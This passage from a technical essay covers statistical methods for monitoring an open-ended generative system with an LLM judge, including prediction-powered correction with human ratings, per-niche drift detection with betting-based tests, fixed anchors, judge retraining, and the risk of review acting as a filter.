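If a system invents new kinds of item, a list of niches drawn up at the start needs a category for items that fit nowhere else. When that category grows, people should rate more of its items, because the judge has less of a track record on them. A new niche has no baseline until people have rated its first items.

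### Correcting the judge with a few human ratings

People can't rate thousands of items, and the judge's average may be wrong. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a judge scores N items, and people rate a separate random sample of n items that the judge has also scored. Write f for a judge's score and Y for a human rating. The estimate of people's average rating is:

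estimate = (1/N) · Σᵢ fᵢ + (1/n) · Σⱼ (Yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first sum runs over the N items that only the judge scored, and the other runs over the n items that people rated too. In words, the estimate is the judge's average plus the average difference between people and the judge. If the judge is 0.12 too generous on average, the correction subtracts 0.12. A 95% confidence interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 · √(σ²_diff / n + σ²_judge / N)

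Here σ_diff is the standard deviation of the differences between people and the judge, and σ_judge is that of the judge's scores.

Suppose the judge gives 5,000 items an average score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. People and the judge both rate another 200 items. The human ratings are 0.12 lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimated average human rating is then 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 · √(0.09/200 + 0.04/5,000), or about 0.04. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from having only 200 human ratings, so scoring another 5,000 items with the judge would hardly reduce it.

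The method makes no assumption about how good the judge is, but the items people rate must come from the same population as the rest. If people rated only items that a filter had passed, the correction would be wrong for everything else. People also have to rate new items at every check, because last month's correction describes the judge's errors on last month's items.

### How much does the judge add?

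An estimate can be valid even if the judge's scores don't improve it. If people's own ratings also had a standard deviation of 0.3, the 200 ratings alone would give a margin of about 0.04, and the 5,000 scores would have added nothing. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's ratings would then be one third, close to the highest correlation that Mishra and colleagues found on maths problems written by models, 0.336.

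A refinement gives the judge less weight when it is less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the average human rating and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average score on the large set and its average on the items people rated. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With the best λ, adding the judge's 5,000 scores would make 200 human ratings about as informative as 224 if R² between scores and ratings were 0.11, the figure for those model-written problems. For human-written problems, R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, which would make the 200 ratings about as informative as 370 to 800. These are rough estimates of how many human ratings a judge might replace, because the R² figures come from small studies that averaged several people's ratings of each problem.

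OMNI-EPIC's judge answers only yes or no, which permits an older kind of correction. If q₁ is the share of interesting items that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of dull items that it rejects, and p the share of all items that it accepts, the true share of interesting items is:

share = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a lenient judge accepts 95% of interesting items and rejects only 40% of dull ones. If it accepts 84% of all items, about 69% of them are interesting. If its acceptance rate later falls to 78%, the interesting share has fallen to about 51%. A six-point drop in the acceptance rate would therefore reflect a drop of about 17 points in the interesting share, so even a lenient judge's answers contain some information about drift. However, estimating the interesting share this way magnifies random errors in the acceptance rate almost threefold.

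*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) supports this approach partly because the result can stay unbiased when the new items differ from those used to measure the judge's errors. The formula allows the proportion of dull items to change, but only if q₀ and q₁ stay the same. An open-ended system is likely to break that condition because it keeps producing new kinds of items, on which nobody has tested the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than this formula. Fresh human ratings are therefore the better choice when the operators can afford them.

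### Using the scores only to choose what people rate

The judge's scores can also help choose which items people rate. The program divides the items into bands by score, and people rate a few random items from each band, in proportion to the band's size. Items the judge liked and disliked then appear in the sample in the same proportions as in the full set. The program averages only the human ratings, weighting each band by its share of the items.

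Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much more a statistical correction would help. They hid existing sets of human judgments and revealed only those each method selected. After they divided the items into ten bands, the best fixed correction of the type they studied reduced the mean squared error by only another 1.00% to 5.27%.

Their main comparisons used a quarter of all the human judgments, though, which is far more than people could provide for most open-ended systems. Spreading 200 ratings across ten niches with ten bands each would leave only two per band. Two or three bands per niche would be more practical, and Liu and colleagues found that a correction helps more when the bands are coarser.

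Concentrating the ratings where the judge's confidence was low sometimes reduced the error a lot, but it increased the error when the judge was confident about items on which people's judgments varied. When methods used early ratings to decide where to collect more, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time in one set of experiments. On a monitor, intervals that are too narrow would cause extra false alarms. Proportional sampling is a safer start, although Liu and colleagues studied preferences between answers and whether evidence supported an answer, not interest.

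### Watching each niche separately

An average over the whole archive can hide a collapse in one part of it. Suppose an archive has ten equal niches, and people's average rating in one of them falls by 0.3. The overall average falls by 0.03, which is within the margin of 0.04 in the earlier example. If people rate 20 items in each niche, the margin for a single niche is about 0.13, so a fall of 0.3 there would be easy to detect. Smaller declines in a single niche may go unnoticed until people have rated more items.

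Separate corrections also help because a judge can be accurate in one niche and poor in another. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) give the example of a judge that can tell whether an answer about the capital of France is correct but not whether advice on cooking a hamburger is acceptable. They estimate the judge's error within each group, choose a separate λ for each, and combine the results, weighted by group size. They prove that, with large samples, the combined estimate of an average is never less precise than the estimate without groups.

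The overall average can also change when the niche averages don't. It falls, for example, if a system gradually produces more of a kind of item that people have always found dull. Operators should therefore track each niche's size as well as its ratings.

### Has the system changed, or the judge?

A falling score can also mean that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses this for companies that use a language model to score their products. A cheap judge scores every item and an expensive judge scores a random portion. The monitor uses the expensive scores to correct the cheap ones, much as it would use human ratings. A second process checks the expensive judge. After every five items, the current version of that judge re-scores one of 200 anchors, which are items with fixed human labels. The anchors stay the same even if the system gets worse, so a lasting change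 in their scores must come from the judge.

The monitor has to check for a change continually, which ordinary statistical tests don't allow. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, each repeat is another chance for one. Li tried repeating a z-test on the most recent anchor scores after every new score. Among streams in which nothing changed, it gave a false alarm on 75% in one dataset and 67% in the other.

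Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. It starts with a wealth of 1, and each re-scored anchor multiplies the wealth by a factor. For a bet that the judge has become harsher, the wealth after n anchors is:

Wₙ = Πᵢ (1 + λᵢ · (q − gᵢ))

Here gᵢ is the judge's score minus the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and q is the average of gᵢ at the start. The size of the bet, λᵢ, depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches a value C is then at most 1/C, no matter how often someone checks it.

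In one dataset, the judge scored five criteria and could become harsher or more lenient on each, so Li ran ten of these processes and raised an alarm if any reached 100. This kept the total chance of a false alarm to at most 10%. For example, suppose q is 0.50, the bet is 1, and the judge becomes harsher by 0.08 on every anchor. The rescaled gap is then 0.46, so each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.04, and the wealth passes 100 after 118 anchors. Real scores vary, so detection would usually take longer.

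Li then combines the two alarms in one rule. If the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the verdict is "judge". If the anchor alarm has not come by then, the verdict is "system". A longer wait delays a "system" verdict but reduces the chance of attributing a change in the judge to the system.

### Li's results

Li tested the method on streams of 1,200 items, with any change coming at item 300. The items came from two datasets, HelpSteer2, which contains assistants' responses, and a set of short summaries of Reddit posts. The judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some runs Li replaced Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored more leniently, and in others gave Pro a stricter prompt. The table shows how often the rule gave the verdict Li wanted.

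| What changed | Verdict wanted | Responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 58 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| System got worse | System | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| More lenient model as judge | Judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt | Judge | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, and system got worse | Judge | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

With the stricter prompt, the rule correctly attributed 110 of 120 runs on responses. These runs are a harder test than those with the lenient judge, because the system monitor detects only falling scores and a lenient judge can't make scores fall. But in half of the 120 runs the system had also got worse, and the rule returns "judge" whenever both alarms come close together. Operators who fixed the judge and then stopped investigating would miss the system's decline.

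Detection also depended on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors, re-scored after every 20 items, the monitor detected the lenient judge in only 4 of 60 runs. The full version still raised no alarm in 17 of the 60 runs on responses where only the system had declined.

Li's results for separate topics are the most relevant to monitoring by niche. Li created a mild decline in helpfulness on one topic, creative writing. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of items, while one that tracked topics separately detected it in 73% of runs with the same budget. However, Li pooled the anchors across topics, so they would be slow to reveal a judge that had changed on only one topic.

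*Who Drifted* is a preprint by one author, and it measures the quality of responses and summaries, not interest. Li also created the system's declines artificially, by drawing items that the expensive judge had scored low and the cheap judge had scored high. The method for repeated checking has a firmer basis because its false-alarm limit is proved.

People could replace the expensive judge in the same structure. The model of interestingness would score every sampled item, people would rate a random portion of them, and each niche would have its own running bet that its average had fallen below the baseline.

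### What fixed anchors can't show

Li's anchors can reveal that a judge has changed, but not that an unchanged judge is failing on new kinds of item. Suppose the judge scores the anchors 0.12 too high throughout a run. The system then moves into a new area, where the judge scores items 0.30 too high, giving an average of 0.70. Because the error on the anchors is still 0.12, operators who relied on them would still subtract 0.12 and report 0.58, when people's true average was 0.40.

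Human ratings of recent items would reveal the larger error. Together, the two kinds of rating separate some of the possible causes:

| Judge's error on anchors | Judge's error on recent items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The judge works as before |
| Changed | Changed | The judge or its prompt has changed |
| Same | Changed | The judge fails on new kinds of item, or people's interests have changed |

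The operators can distinguish the two explanations in the last row by asking people to rate the anchors again. If the new ratings match the old ones, people's interests have probably stayed the same and the judge is at fault. Similarly, Li recommends renewing the labels from time to time because the standard behind them can become outdated. People may find an item less interesting the second time they see it, but new raters from the same population would avoid this problem.

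Anchors for interest also need a fixed context. If the program re-scored an anchor against the current archive, the anchor's score could fall simply because the archive had grown. The program therefore has to store each anchor with the list of existing items that the judge saw when first scoring it.

### Do a judge's biases cancel?

Arguably, a monitor doesn't need human ratings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures whether retraining has changed how a model behaves, for example whether it still refuses harmful requests. A judge labels the model's answers before and after retraining. Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel in the comparison if they stay the same, unless the judge can't detect any of the change in behavior.

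This argument works well for Kaplan's experiments, because the model answers the same questions both times. In an open-ended system, later items differ from earlier ones and are often harder, so a judge's preference for difficulty would not cancel out.

Kaplan's checks on the measurement itself would transfer more easily. One compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The operators of an archive could do the same by splitting a single batch at random and running the monitor on both halves. Kaplan also creates changes of known size by training models on medical advice with varying proportions of subtly harmful answers. When the measurement shows no change, Kaplan reports how large a change it could have missed.

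Operators could test the monitor by mixing dull items into a sample to lower its average rating by a known amount. Suppose people's average rating is 0.58, and numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood" average 0.20. If repeats replace a share d of the items, the average falls by 0.38d. A comparison between two checks, each with a margin of error of 0.04, has a margin of about 0.06. Repeats would therefore have to make up about 16% of the sample before the fall exceeded the margin, and about 22% before the monitor detected it four times out of five. This test would measure the monitor's sensitivity to a familiar kind of dullness, but not to kinds of drift that nobody has thought of, because operators couldn't add those to the sample.

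Kaplan's results also support tracking parts separately. In a preliminary run, the average over seven aspects of behaviour didn't change, although some individual aspects shifted clearly.

### Retraining the judge

If the ratings show that the judge is wrong, it could be retrained. Zhang and colleagues propose a way to do this, called Open-Endedness with Human Feedback, but report no experiment with it. It follows reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's judgments about something that is easier to recognise than to define, such as a good backflip. Besides correcting the judge's mistakes, the training could teach it about skills that are new to it or adapt it to a particular field.

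Retraining the judge would help most with a failure that fixed anchors miss, which is that new kinds of item may appear that the judge can't assess reliably. But retraining also changes how the judge scores, so scores from before and after aren't directly comparable. A judge that never changes gives comparable scores but may fit the archive less well each month.

The operators could retrain the judge that guides the system and keep an older version for monitoring. Whenever they switch versions, they could have both score the same items to measure how much of any jump comes from the update. Another option is to track the corrected estimate, which is meant to match people's average rating whichever judge supplies the scores. A more generous judge would need a larger correction, and the estimate would stay about the same apart from random error. Comparisons over time should therefore use the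 corrected estimates, with the raw scores as a secondary record.

This only works if the ratings that correct the judge are separate from the ones that train it. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the model making the predictions is independent of the data used to correct it. If a judge trains on 200 ratings and then scores the same 200 items, its errors on them will be smaller than on other items, and the correction will be too small. Training on the anchors would cause a similar problem, because the judge could learn their labels and appear accurate while failing on everything else. An operator with 400 ratings might use half to train the judge and half to check it, so each check would require twice as many ratings in total.

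### Room for low-scoring items

A monitor helps stepping stones only if the archive keeps them and the system sometimes builds on them. Many systems will also need a filter because they can't work on everything. They can limit the damage from wrong rejections by keeping low-scoring items and reserving a fixed share of choices for them.

OMNI already keeps its boring tasks, but it gives them a thousandth of their normal weight, so they get almost no practice. Reserving a share of choices for low-scoring items makes the amount of attention they get explicit. If that share is 10%, the items are picked at random, and the archive holds 100 of them, the system will choose a particular one after 1,000 choices on average. With 900 items, the average wait is 9,000 choices, so the protection weakens as low-scoring items accumulate.

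The system can shorten the wait for unusual items by picking a niche at random and then an item within it. Suppose the 900 items belong to 30 niches, and a misjudged stepping stone is in a niche with only ten low-scoring items. Its average wait would fall from 9,000 choices to 3,000. An item in a niche with 100 others would take longer to be picked than before, but such items are more likely to have close substitutes.

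The closest evidence that this might do little harm comes from Earle and colleagues' Picbreeder experiment, in which making a quarter of the selections random increased variety without making the images less recognisable. But they chose at random from all the images in a session, not only from those the model rated poorly.

Reserved choices would also help the operators estimate how often the judge wrongly rejects stepping stones, which is not known at present. The system could randomly pick some high-scoring and some low-scoring items and give them the same number of chances. The operators could then compare how many of each led to something people valued. They can't make this estimate if the system never builds on low-scoring items, however long it runs.

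### How review can become a filter

An alarm that only prompts human review can still change what survives. Suppose a healthy niche has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, and reviewers respond to one alarm in ten by telling the system to stop working there. The chance that the niche is still open after 100 checks is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. For a niche that the judge rates as strange, with a false-alarm rate of 20%, the chance falls to about 13%. Odd niches are therefore the most likely to close, even though no program deletes them.

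Running bets like Li's would reduce this pressure by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. If that chance is at most 10% for a niche, and reviewers close a niche after one alarm in ten, a first false alarm would close at most 1% of healthy niches. The limit holds only if the bets use fresh human ratings. If they used only the judge's scores, a niche that the judge scored too low would set off alarms even if people found it interesting.

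Reviewers may also defer to the alarm, since someone who knows that a model has marked a niche as dull will probably look for reasons to agree. To guard against this, the operators can mix items from niches with and without alarms, hide the scores, and ask reviewers to rate everything before they learn which niches raised alarms. The operators can also ask more than one group of reviewers, because a niche that bores most people may still have a few enthusiasts.

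The monitor's scores can also influence what the system produces indirectly, if operators rewrite the generator's prompt after each alarm and keep whichever version makes the alarms stop. Goodhart's law then applies to the scores as it would if they were used as a filter. Fresh human ratings make this harder to do by accident, but they too can become a target if the operators keep adjusting the system to please the same raters.

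The operators could record every change they make after an alarm and exempt a random group of niches from those changes. They would need to choose the group before the first alarm and keep it running even when its scores fell. If the exempt niches later produced more of what people valued than the others did, the changes would have been doing harm.
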